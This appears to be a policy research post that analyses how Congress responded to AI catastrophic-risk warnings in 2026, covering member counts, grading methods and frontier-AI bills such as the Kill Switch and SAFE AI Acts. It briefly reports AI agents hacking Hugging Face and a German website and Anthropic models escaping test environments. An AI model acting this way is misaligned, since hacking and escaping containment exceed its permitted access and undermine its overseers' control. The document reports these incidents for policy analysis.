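Earlier statements offer a rough test. Of the 27 people in the table's first four rows, at least 12 had already said or signed something about severe risks from AI:

- Seven were on Roe's January list as at least possibly safety-minded: Sanders, Beyer, Blumenthal, Lieu, Murphy, Hawley and Moran.
- Khanna, Trahan and Obernolte had signed the May letter on AI and hacking, which also mentioned biological and nuclear weapons.
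- Casar had called for hearings and a ban on superintelligence before Coxon resigned.
- Schumer had helped write the 2024 roadmap that mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios".

For these 12, the surge mostly reflected concerns they already held, which now reached a larger audience. Beyer made a similar point when he said he hoped the warnings would "help my colleagues understand" the need for broad regulation.

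The other 15 are seven Democrats and eight Republicans, so new voices were more common among the Republicans. But six of the eight Republicans appear because MS NOW interviewed them, and they might have given the same answers in August if a reporter had asked. The seventh, Cruz, was working on a bill that Thune had described in July as long under way. The eighth, Luna, requested a session on "what the future of the U.S. looks like," which could be about jobs.

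A member announcing a change of mind would be better evidence of a new belief. The closest example is a letter from Hawley and Blumenthal, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI, and wrote that recent hacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. They credited the summer's incidents, not Coxon's resignation.

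Khanna's position had changed more visibly. At the June 2025 hearing on China, he talked mainly about jobs for young graduates. By September 2026, he was asking Chinese companies how they would switch off an AI system that humans no longer controlled. The change could have come at any time in those 15 months, and his new committee post gave him a reason to take up the subject.

The timing suggests that attention mattered more than evidence. Congress largely ignored the break-ins, which were evidence of what AI agents had done, but responded within a day to Coxon and Hubinger, who mostly reported opinions. Still, some of the members who newly spoke up may have sincerely changed their minds. A member who had assumed that only outsiders worried about extinction learned something important on hearing that Anthropic's own safety researchers shared the worry.

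### After the first two weeks

Trump did not change his position. On 21 September he was still assuring people that robots would not attack them any time soon, Raw Story reported in *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). But he agreed to discuss AI with Johnson and technology executives on 29 September, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. In the same week, attorneys general from 23 states wrote to congressional leaders asking for comprehensive federal regulation.

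Congress continued to discuss the subject for a while. On 23 September it held a hearing on whether the United States and China could reach an enforceable agreement on catastrophic AI risks. A week later Khanna asked the US intelligence agencies to assess how well the country could respond to losing control of an advanced AI system, and how well China's leaders understood the danger. By then most House members were campaigning, so a lack of speeches in October is weak evidence that they had lost interest.

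The election results are also ambiguous. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two, so many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. The results of local data centre measures suggest they were, since 40 of 41 went against the industry.

Two weeks after the election, an AI safety researcher who writes as ethanelasky thought Congress might pass a bipartisan safety bill in its next session. But the same writer said in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (2026) that AI safety bills attract little public attention compared with most issues. A voter could easily care a great deal about a nearby data centre without having heard of a bill on testing frontier models.

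Elissa Slotkin, whom none of the September reports above mention, made the most important later statement. In December, three months after Coxon's post, she called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models. The election was well past by then, so she no longer had a campaign reason to follow the news.

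## The November 2026 AI Risk Record and why the counts differ

After the September warnings, anyone counting worried legislators had many more statements to draw on. On 19 November 2026, just over two weeks after the midterms, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) announced the AI Risk Record, a website that grades members of Congress on what they have said about the danger from AI. Amram found 162 members of the incoming Congress who had taken catastrophic risk from AI seriously. In January, Roe had named 21 members who took AGI seriously. The two totals measure different things, so comparing them does not show how fast concern grew.

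### How the grades work

Oz Amram made the AI Risk Record after failing to find a good record of what members of Congress had said about existential risk from AI. Claude did all the initial grading. Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade and made "a few tweaks", but had not checked the House as thoroughly.

Members get an A or a B if they have made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Those grades went to 42 of the 100 senators and 120 of the 435 representatives (about 28 percent), or 30 percent of Congress.

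Amram compares an A with a B only once, calling Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland "a strong 'A'" and his fellow Democrat Chuck Schumer "only a B". Van Hollen was challenging Schumer to become Senate majority leader. Schumer has the longer record, since he helped write the 2024 roadmap and demanded a classified briefing for all senators in September. The higher grade therefore seems to depend on how strongly a member speaks rather than how much he has done.

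Amram's example of a strong statement is a post in which Van Hollen wrote, "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today." This sentence makes clear who is in danger and when, but not whether the danger is misuse of AI or loss of control over it. Van Hollen may have explained that elsewhere.

Amram also uses "existential" and "catastrophic" almost interchangeably. The announcement's title is a question about existential risk, but the count is of members who take catastrophic risk seriously, and Amram then calls it encouraging that so many senators take "the existential stakes" seriously. Catastrophic risk is the broader term, so the safest reading is that 42 senators are concerned about catastrophe and some of them are also concerned about extinction.

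The totals also do not show how the members divide by party. The 162 members very likely include some Republicans, because Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have made strong statements too. But the count of 42 senators is not itself evidence that the concern is bipartisan. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 260 in the House, enough to account for all 162 members.

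Amram also tracks members' stated positions on four AI safety topics, separately from the grades. Members who agree about the danger often disagree about the remedy, as Ted Budd and Bernie Sanders did in September, and a single grade could not show that difference.

If representatives had received an A or a B as often as senators, about 183 representatives would have those grades instead of 120. This gap may have more to do with publicity than with belief. Senators represent whole states and attract more reporters, so an AI model searching for their views will usually find more. A representative who has thought just as hard about the subject, but whose remarks appeared only in a local newspaper, could easily get a lower grade.

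### DConAI and the evidence on X

While building the site, Amram came across DConAI.org, a similar project that had started recently. Amram says it covers more topics and has graphs of support over time, but has probably had less human review. In a comment on the announcement, Roe recalled that DConAI collects posts from X, formerly Twitter, and thought a merger could be a good move. Amram was also collecting posts from X and had already contacted DConAI's creators about combining the projects.

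A merger would combine Amram's checking with DConAI's history, but it would also create more to check. One grade and four policy positions for each of 535 members already require up to 2,675 judgements. A tracker with ten topics would require 5,350, or about 178 hours of work at two minutes each. This workload is presumably why Amram concentrated on the Senate.

The large number of posts on X makes them good evidence to search, but anyone who wants to cover all of Congress has to use software to read most of them. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) describes Caucus Pulse, a program that a staffer for House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries built largely with Claude. The Washington Sun, which first reported on the program, found that it had gone through 114,647 posts in roughly six weeks, from hundreds of accounts, mostly those of House members and journalists. At ten seconds a post, a person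 would need almost 320 hours to read them all.

Caucus Pulse also shows why a lack of posts is weak evidence of what members believe. In a September memo, it advised Jeffries not to echo Jacob Coxon's concerns, given Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office told Newsweek that he did not know about the program and never used its material. But human advisers can give the same advice, and a politician who followed it would look unconcerned in any tracker that relies on public statements.

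### The US counts side by side

The table compares the AI Risk Record with the two earlier counts. The June figures come from NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, in which Anusha Mathur sorted members by their general attitude to AI.

| | *What Washington Says About AGI* | NOTUS | Amram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2026 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
| Test | Takes AGI seriously | Is generally critical of AI, positive about it, or mixed | Has made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously |
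| Evidence | Public statements that Claude found on the web | Public statements, AI bills and members' replies | Public statements, including posts on X |
| Human checking | Every quotation in the post, and some of the scores | A journalist sorted the members, emailed all of them and heard back from 48 | Nearly every senator; the House less thoroughly |
| Members outside the result | 151 with no substantial quotations, and others who did not seem to take AGI seriously | About 280 with too little material | 373 with neither an A nor a B |
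| Result | 21 members, of whom 11 were clearly safety-minded | Nearly 60% of Democrats critical; nearly 70% of Republicans positive | 42 senators and 120 representatives |

Mathur's result measures general attitudes to AI, so it cannot be combined with the other two to show a trend. The table excludes Newsweek's scorecard for the same reason.

### Why 21 to 162 is not an eightfold rise

The apparent increase depends on which January figure one uses. The 162 is roughly eight times the 21 members on Roe's list. But seven of the 21 were mainly concerned about the race with China, and leaving them out, which might be a better comparison, makes the increase nearly twelve times. Counting only the 11 clearly safety-minded members makes it nearly fifteen times. None of these ratios is right, because Roe picked out safety-minded members only from among those who took AGI seriously, whereas Amram's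 description of an A or a B does not mention AGI.

The May 2026 letter on AI and hacking, which also mentioned biological and nuclear weapons, shows how much the count depends on the test. Only five of its 35 signers were on Roe's list. A grader who counted signing the letter as taking catastrophic risk seriously would add 30 names, more than Roe's entire list. A grader who wanted members to describe the catastrophe in their own words might add none.

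Roe relied on web searches, whereas Amram also collected posts from X. A member who had been posting there about superintelligence since 2024 could therefore be missing from the January count but included in November's, even if their views hadn't changed.

By November, members had also had more occasions to speak. Solender described Congress as "gripped by AI panic" in the week of Coxon's resignation. The AI Risk Record's description suggests that it counts everyone who has ever made a suitable statement. If so, a single post from September could keep a member on the list for years, and the total would rise whenever AI is in the news but hardly fall when members lose interest.

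Finally, Roe covered the old Congress and Amram the new one. Suppose that 40 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans take the risk seriously. That would be about 107 members in the outgoing House, with 214 Democrats and 217 Republicans, and about 121 in the new one, with 260 Democrats and 173 Republicans. The election alone would have added about 14 members, which is noticeable but far too small to explain most of the difference between the counts.

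Public acknowledgement almost certainly rose during 2026. Several of the members who spoke in September had no earlier statement on severe AI risk in the main lists and letters, and some of them, such as Kennedy, were very blunt. But we cannot tell by comparing Roe's total with Amram's whether the number of members acknowledging the risk doubled or grew much more than that.

### The pass mark and the silent members

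The count also depends on how strong a statement must be to qualify. OpenPolicyAI's *All Politicians* gives 100 senators a percentage score for "AI governance alignment" but sets no pass mark. The score reflects support for certain policies more than belief in a danger. The list is also out of date, since it includes James Lankford and Markwayne Mullin as Oklahoma's senators, and Alan Armstrong held one of those seats by June 2026. Still, the number of senators who qualify varies widely across three possible pass marks.

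| Pass mark | Democrats and independents | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33 | 29 | 62 |
| 80% | 26 | 25 | 51 |
| 81% | 12 | 5 | 17 |

Because 34 senators score exactly 80 percent, raising the pass mark from 80 to 81 removes two thirds of the senators who pass and turns an almost even party split into a mostly Democratic one. For 21 of the 34, OpenPolicyAI gives its confidence in the score as 44 or 45 percent. When so many senators from both parties get nearly identical results, the scores probably rest on the same thin evidence, such as a vote that almost everyone cast the same way.

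Letter grades have the same weakness, though it is harder to see. Amram's count of 42 senators includes everyone with a B. A stricter campaigner could count only the A grades, which would remove Schumer and perhaps many others. Publishing separate totals for A and B would help more than arguing about the cutoff.

Scores are also hard to interpret for members who have said little. At the bottom of OpenPolicyAI's list, six Republicans and two Democrats each have a score of 30 percent with 26 percent confidence. The list does not explain this, but it looks like a default for senators with little or no evidence. One of the eight is Ted Cruz, who said in September that he was working with John Thune on a bill about catastrophic risks. Thune's score is 100 percent. Cruz's low score may reflect a lack of data, but a reader would probably read it as opposition.

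Members who have said nothing about the risk don't belong in a count of acknowledgements, but their silence is a problem when people use that count to estimate what Congress believes. Suppose that in November 151 members still had nothing substantial on record, as in January. If none of them was privately worried, the worried share of Congress would be 30 percent, made up of the 162 members named in the AI Risk Record. If all of them were, it would be 59 percent. The true share could be anywhere between, and more careful grading of the members who have spoken would not narrow the range.

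### When a correct total has the wrong names

An AI grader can report almost exactly the right number of members and still be wrong about many of them. Suppose 100 of the 435 representatives meet a test. If the grader finds 85 of them and wrongly credits 5 percent of the other 335, or about 17, it will report about 102. These error rates are invented, but they would be respectable for a difficult judgement about what politicians mean.

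| | Truly meet the test | Do not meet it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader credits them | 85 | 17 | 102 |
| Grader does not | 15 | 318 | 333 |
| Total | 100 | 335 | 435 |

The grader wrongly lists 17 members and misses 15 who are worried. These errors nearly cancel out, so its total of 102 is only two above the true count. The list is good enough for judging roughly how common the concern was, but someone using it to decide whom to ask to co-sponsor a bill would waste one meeting in six.

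The same errors distort the count more when few members qualify. If only 20 representatives met the test, the grader would find 17 of them and wrongly credit about 21 others, so more than half the names would be wrong and the total would be nearly double the correct number. Counts of rare opinions, such as wanting to ban superintelligence, therefore call for more caution than counts of common ones.

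Errors can also make a list look more bipartisan than it is. Suppose the new House has 262 Democrats and 173 Republicans, and that 80 of the 100 worried members are Democrats. With the same error rates for both parties, the grader counts about 77 Democrats and 25 Republicans as worried. The Republican share rises from 20 percent to 24 percent because Republicans have nearly as many unworried members as Democrats do for the grader to count by mistake, but far fewer worried members for it to miss.

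Checking improves the total only if it covers both credited and uncredited members. A person who reviewed just the 102 credited names would remove the 17 mistakes and publish a total of 85. Those names would all be correct, but the total would be 15 too low because nobody had looked for members who were wrongly left out. Amram's review of the Senate avoids this by covering nearly all senators, including those with low grades.

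This review led to only "a few tweaks", which is mildly reassuring about Claude's grades for the House. If five senators' grades had changed, for instance, the same rate would mean about 22 changes among representatives, and some of those would be from A to B, which does not affect the total. But a reviewer who sees Claude's grade first may accept it in doubtful cases where they would otherwise have chosen a different one. Claude also probably had less evidence on the average representative, so it may have made more mistakes in grading the House. Amram could measure both effects by asking another person to grade 50 randomly chosen representatives from the same statements, without seeing Claude's grades.

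### How to measure a change over time

Changing the grader can raise the count even when no member has said anything new. Suppose an earlier grader searched fewer sources, found only half of the same 100 worried representatives, and wrongly credited 1 percent of those who were not worried. Its count would be about 53. Switching to the grader in the table above would raise the count to 102.

To measure real growth, a compiler would have to keep the method the same and change only the dates. It would take a few steps:

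1. Collect each member's statements with their dates, using the same sources for every period.
2. Write one test, fix the pass mark, and have the same version of the same AI model apply it throughout.
3. Grade what each member had said by the middle of January, June and November 2026, hiding the dates so that the grader does not expect to find a rise.
4. Report members who served throughout the period separately from those who joined or left.
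5. Publish the number of members who made a qualifying statement during each period, alongside the number who had ever made one.

The last step would show whether members kept talking about the danger after September or stopped after one post. The fourth would separate increases due to persuasion from those due to elections. If 30 sitting members had newly qualified and 20 new members were already worried when elected, the total would rise by 50, but only the 30 would be evidence that the warnings had changed what members were willing to say.

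Chamber of Progress, a centre-left technology industry group, has already done something similar with one kind of source. Its *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* describes how the group used AI to examine what members said at hearings on AI during 2023. The group found that by the end of the year members were focusing more on specific harms and remedies. Republicans were far more likely to raise China and American competitiveness, while Democrats were far more likely to raise discrimination, misinformation and labour. Hearings have official dates and transcripts, so they are useful for tracking trends. However, they leave out members who do not sit on the relevant committees, and Chamber of Progress represents an industry with an interest in which kind of regulation members prefer.

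For catastrophic risk, DConAI's graphics of support over time are the closest thing to such a record, provided that its method and sources stayed the same throughout. Amram promised to update the AI Risk Record every week, so anyone who saves each version could follow changes from November onwards. To measure the effect of the September warnings, Amram would have to grade the statements that members made before them.

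## Caucus membership, bills and votes in Congress

On 19 November 2026, the day Amram announced the AI Risk Record, 29 representatives launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Newsweek covered the launch in December. Three of the representatives also published an outline for a law on the most advanced AI. Launching a caucus or outlining a law commits members to more than a remark does, but by early December no bill on catastrophic risk from advanced AI appears to have had a floor vote in either chamber.

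### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

In *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), from Rep. Whitesides' office, the caucus's founders warned of "catastrophic misuse, loss of control over advanced systems, and threats to national security". They cited the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in July and three incidents in which Anthropic's models got out of test environments.

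The members plan to write bills and endorse existing bipartisan ones. After a serious AI incident, they want to bring in developers, officials and experts to brief Congress. They also hope to raise public awareness and give colleagues outside the relevant committees a way to contribute. They promise to endorse only bipartisan bills, so they could not back founding member Greg Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence unless a Republican joined it.

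The co-chairs are two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran. The other 26 founding members are 19 Democrats and 7 Republicans:

- Democrats: Yassamin Ansari, Greg Casar, Yvette Clarke, Bill Foster, Valerie Foushee, Josh Gottheimer, Jim Himes, Sara Jacobs, Ro Khanna, Sam Liccardo, Ted Lieu, Zoe Lofgren, Doris Matsui, April McClain Delaney, Scott Peters, Brad Sherman, Suhas Subramanyam, Ritchie Torres and Lori Trahan.
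- Republicans: Ben Cline, Mike Flood, Pat Harrigan, Mike Kennedy, Celeste Maloy, Blake Moore and Jay Obernolte.

Including the co-chairs, the founding members make up about 10 percent of the Democrats in the outgoing House and under 4 percent of the Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls seven Republicans a notable number, given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. That seems fair, since Trump had called the danger a hoax two months earlier. But of the 19 Republicans who had signed the May letter on AI and hacking, three (Moran, Obernolte and Harrigan) helped found the caucus, compared with nine of the 16 Democrats who had signed. Perhaps nobody asked the other Republicans to join, or perhaps they were comfortable with a letter about software security but not with a group devoted to AI safety.

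The founders disagree widely about what to do. Casar wants to ban superintelligence, while Torres has called for American dominance in AI. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte wants Congress to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer led the opposition to Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill in June, then joined the caucus alongside them.

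The list is also a poor guide to which members are most worried. At the June 2025 hearing on China, four members voiced a fear of losing control of AI, but only Moran is a founder. The other three, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Jill Tokuda and Neal Dunn, are not on the list.

### Eight bills compared

The table compares eight proposals on frontier AI. It lists the two versions of the FRONTIER Act separately because their sponsors and effects on state law differ.

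| Bill | Sponsors | Central requirement | Effect on state law | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Government testing before release | No override reported | Introduced September 2025; referred to Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Developers must be able to shut down their most powerful systems | No override reported | Introduced July 2026 |
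| FRONTIER Act, first version (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin (R); Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam (D) | Safety frameworks, outside audits and incident reports | Blocks new state laws on some of the same subjects | Introduced July 2026 |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Whitesides (D), Harrigan (R) | Government tracking of AI systems that do AI research | No override reported | Introduced, probably in August 2026 |
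| Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | No override reported | Unveiled September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Trahan (D) | Outside evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Keeps stronger state laws | On the table in December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Government approval before release | Keeps stronger state laws | Introduced December 2026 |
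| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs (D); Maloy (R) | Government testing and binding safety standards | Keeps stronger state laws | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

The table lists 18 legislators: ten Democrats, seven Republicans and Bernie Sanders. More members may have added their names later, but 18 is far fewer than the 162 who received an A or a B from Amram for their statements.

Sponsorship of strict bills does not split neatly by party. No Republican sponsored the ban or the MONITOR Act, but Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the bill that would require testing before release.

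### Monitoring, testing and shutting down

The Whitesides–Harrigan bill would require the least of AI companies. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from his office, Whitesides warned that small glitches could grow into major security risks if people "let machines train machines", and said Washington was "essentially flying blind". Under the bill, the federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own and test models for this ability before release. It could also request internal figures from companies that have testing agreements with it, such as how much work they complete without human review.

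Whitesides and Harrigan presented the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. The employees had asked the government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The bill only provides for measuring that development, though a government would need such measurements before it could enforce a limit. A company without a testing agreement would apparently not have to hand over anything.

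The bill is about recursive self-improvement, so sponsoring it is fairly good evidence of concern about that danger, and better evidence than Harrigan's signature on the May letter.

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a tougher bill a year earlier. It would require developers to submit systems that use more than a set amount of computing power to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but a threshold based on it could miss a dangerous model trained with less.

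The two senators introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). By December, AIP's page on the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), listed one co-sponsor and no action since its introduction. The senators were still asking for a vote in September 2026, while the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, was negotiating a different bill.

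The Kill Switch Act is the most direct response to loss of control. Lieu and Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, as Lieu explained in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), from his office. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use it if the government thought a model too dangerous. But a switch works only on machines that the company controls, so it might do little about a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

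At least one senior Republican has come to support the idea. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In January, Roe had judged him to be concerned mostly or only about the race with China.

Moran has also introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. Developers would have to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents. If the bill had been law, OpenAI would probably have had a week to tell the government about its models' break-in at a German website, if the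 department's reporting thresholds covered it.

### How the FRONTIER Act lost its Republicans

Much of the disagreement in Congress is about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Suppose federal law required an outside audit every two years and California required one every year. Companies in California would still need yearly audits if the federal rule were only a minimum, but an audit every two years would be enough if it preempted state law.

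The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes Obernolte and Trahan's June draft of the Great American AI Act, which included a three-year block on state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists four more supporters: Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The House Democratic Commission on AI, however, opposed the 269-page draft within hours. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws.

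On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte introduced its part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, reports that the same five colleagues co-sponsored the bill, giving it three sponsors from each party.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. The commerce secretary could also order a developer to suspend a model, even one used only inside the company.

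The sponsors had narrowed the preemption as well. States would lose the power to pass new laws on frontier developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Peters defended this in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, saying he wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

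Bullock was now much more positive, calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Trahan's office included this in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill that naturally leaves out opponents. Even so, several supporters in it had reservations. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, for example, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

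Many Democrats still considered preemption unacceptable after the changes. Hashim and Irwin report that party leaders also resented Trahan for bypassing them. By early December Trahan had a revised FRONTIER Act that left stronger state laws in place, but it had no Republican sponsor. She said she was still talking to Obernolte.

The change to preemption is the most likely reason for Obernolte's absence, because his summary of the first version listed avoiding a patchwork of state rules as one of its aims, though his absence may have other causes. If so, the six original sponsors agreed on audits and incident reports but not on what should happen to state laws.

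### The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the proposed ban

At least one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, was willing to sponsor strict federal rules that left state laws alone. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, Maloy said the SAFE AI Act "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling". Three of the seven Republicans who joined the caucus as ordinary members come from Utah, which has only four House seats. They may have found federal rules of this kind easier to support because they were concerned for the state's own authority.

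Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the SAFE AI Act with the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, and judge it the strongest of the three. Under each bill, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have advanced models evaluated, and the government could block dangerous ones. The main differences are in who does the testing and what a developer must prove:

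- **FRONTIER:** independent organisations evaluate the models, and the bill sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR:** independent organisations evaluate the models, and a developer needs the government's approval before releasing one.
- **SAFE AI:** government evaluators work inside the companies and test models before anyone uses them, even internally. Models must meet the government's safety standards, and developers are liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

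The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how quickly a company's models improve or what goes into developing them. CAISI might, for example, cap the computing power a company uses for each new model at twice what it used for the previous one. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to directly address the pace of AI and recursive self-improvement. That is fair if addressing the pace means slowing development, but Sanders and Casar had already proposed banning the most advanced development, and the comparison does not include their proposal.

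The biggest weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028. Passage by January would be unusually fast for a bill that has not yet been formally introduced. Beyer said in November that the drafters were still seeking advice from experts and working with the relevant committees.

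Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by the Targeted News Service. In September, he had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that he had been "hearing about the existential threat to humankind for years". He went beyond reporting other people's fears, writing that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", and he supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies. His later bill strongly suggests that these remarks were more than a passing reaction to that week's news.

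Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. The White House had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Republicans who reject the bill could therefore be objecting to a permanent legal requirement, or to the bill's author, rather than to government checks on AI.

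Sanders and Casar unveiled the most restrictive bill on 23 September. It would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Development of other advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before public release. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

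The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about its potential for medicine. But the ban may cover more than he intends, because ordinary chatbots can already write a convincing lie. Its scope would depend largely on how the new department tested for deception.

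The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Others objected to a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement. The bill would require the government to seek such an agreement, but Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The technology governance expert Nuala O'Connor later told Newsweek it was uncertain whether the government had any legal mechanism to order an industry-wide pause. Her doubt is a stronger objection to a pause by presidential order than to the bill, because Congress could try to create such a mechanism by law.

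Hashim and Irwin called the ban a radical position but said it was gaining support. For Sanders, the bill turned a call for a ban into specific legal duties and penalties.

### The Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune talks

In the week of Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction, sources told Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that only the bill Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating had a chance of becoming law before 2027. The sources said the senators might introduce it the following week. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection".

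Cruz described the bill as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". His wording is narrower than the "catastrophic risks" news reports usually mentioned, and it sounds more like a concern about misuse than about AI systems escaping control.

The senators were considering a "duty of care" that would have let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government would also have been able to block unsafe models and that the draft would have overridden state AI laws.

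On 16 September a coalition of campaign groups wrote to Thune and Chuck Schumer with almost the opposite request on state law. They wanted the federal government to set binding standards and states to keep the right to go further. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), warned of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The signers included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies.

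A duty of care might not have met their demand for binding standards. If the law required only "reasonable steps", a company could decide that two weeks of testing was reasonable, and the commerce secretary would have to argue afterwards that it was not. A binding standard would specify the tests in advance. But under a duty of care, Congress would not have to rewrite the law whenever better tests became available.

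The talks had stalled by 29 September. Klobuchar and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that the committee would now have to take up any bill in the "lame duck" period between the election and the new Congress. On 9 October Hashim and Irwin wrote that a deal was a long way off, but some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill in the lame-duck period.

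The senators had apparently produced no bill by early December. None of the three proposals that Hashim and colleagues considered serious at the time came from these talks.

Cruz will also lose the committee chair in January. Maria Cantwell of Washington is due to take over for the Democrats. Her October framework called for "constant oversight" of frontier models but did not discuss preemption. The technology policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that there would be no compromise unless she was serious about overriding state laws on frontier AI.

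### Slotkin's proposed joint committee

The bills also differ on which part of government should be in charge. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy, Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security, and Sanders and Casar want a new department. Several other bills rely on Commerce. Different congressional committees oversee these departments, and each committee's leaders may prefer a bill that keeps AI under their jurisdiction.

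Elissa Slotkin's proposed committee is modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which, unlike most joint committees, could send its own bills to the House and Senate. A new committee with that power could try to combine the rival AI bills, whereas one without it would mainly hold hearings and write reports. Slotkin would probably meet resistance from committee leaders who don't want to lose work, as supporters of a House select committee on AI did in September.

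### Votes on other AI issues

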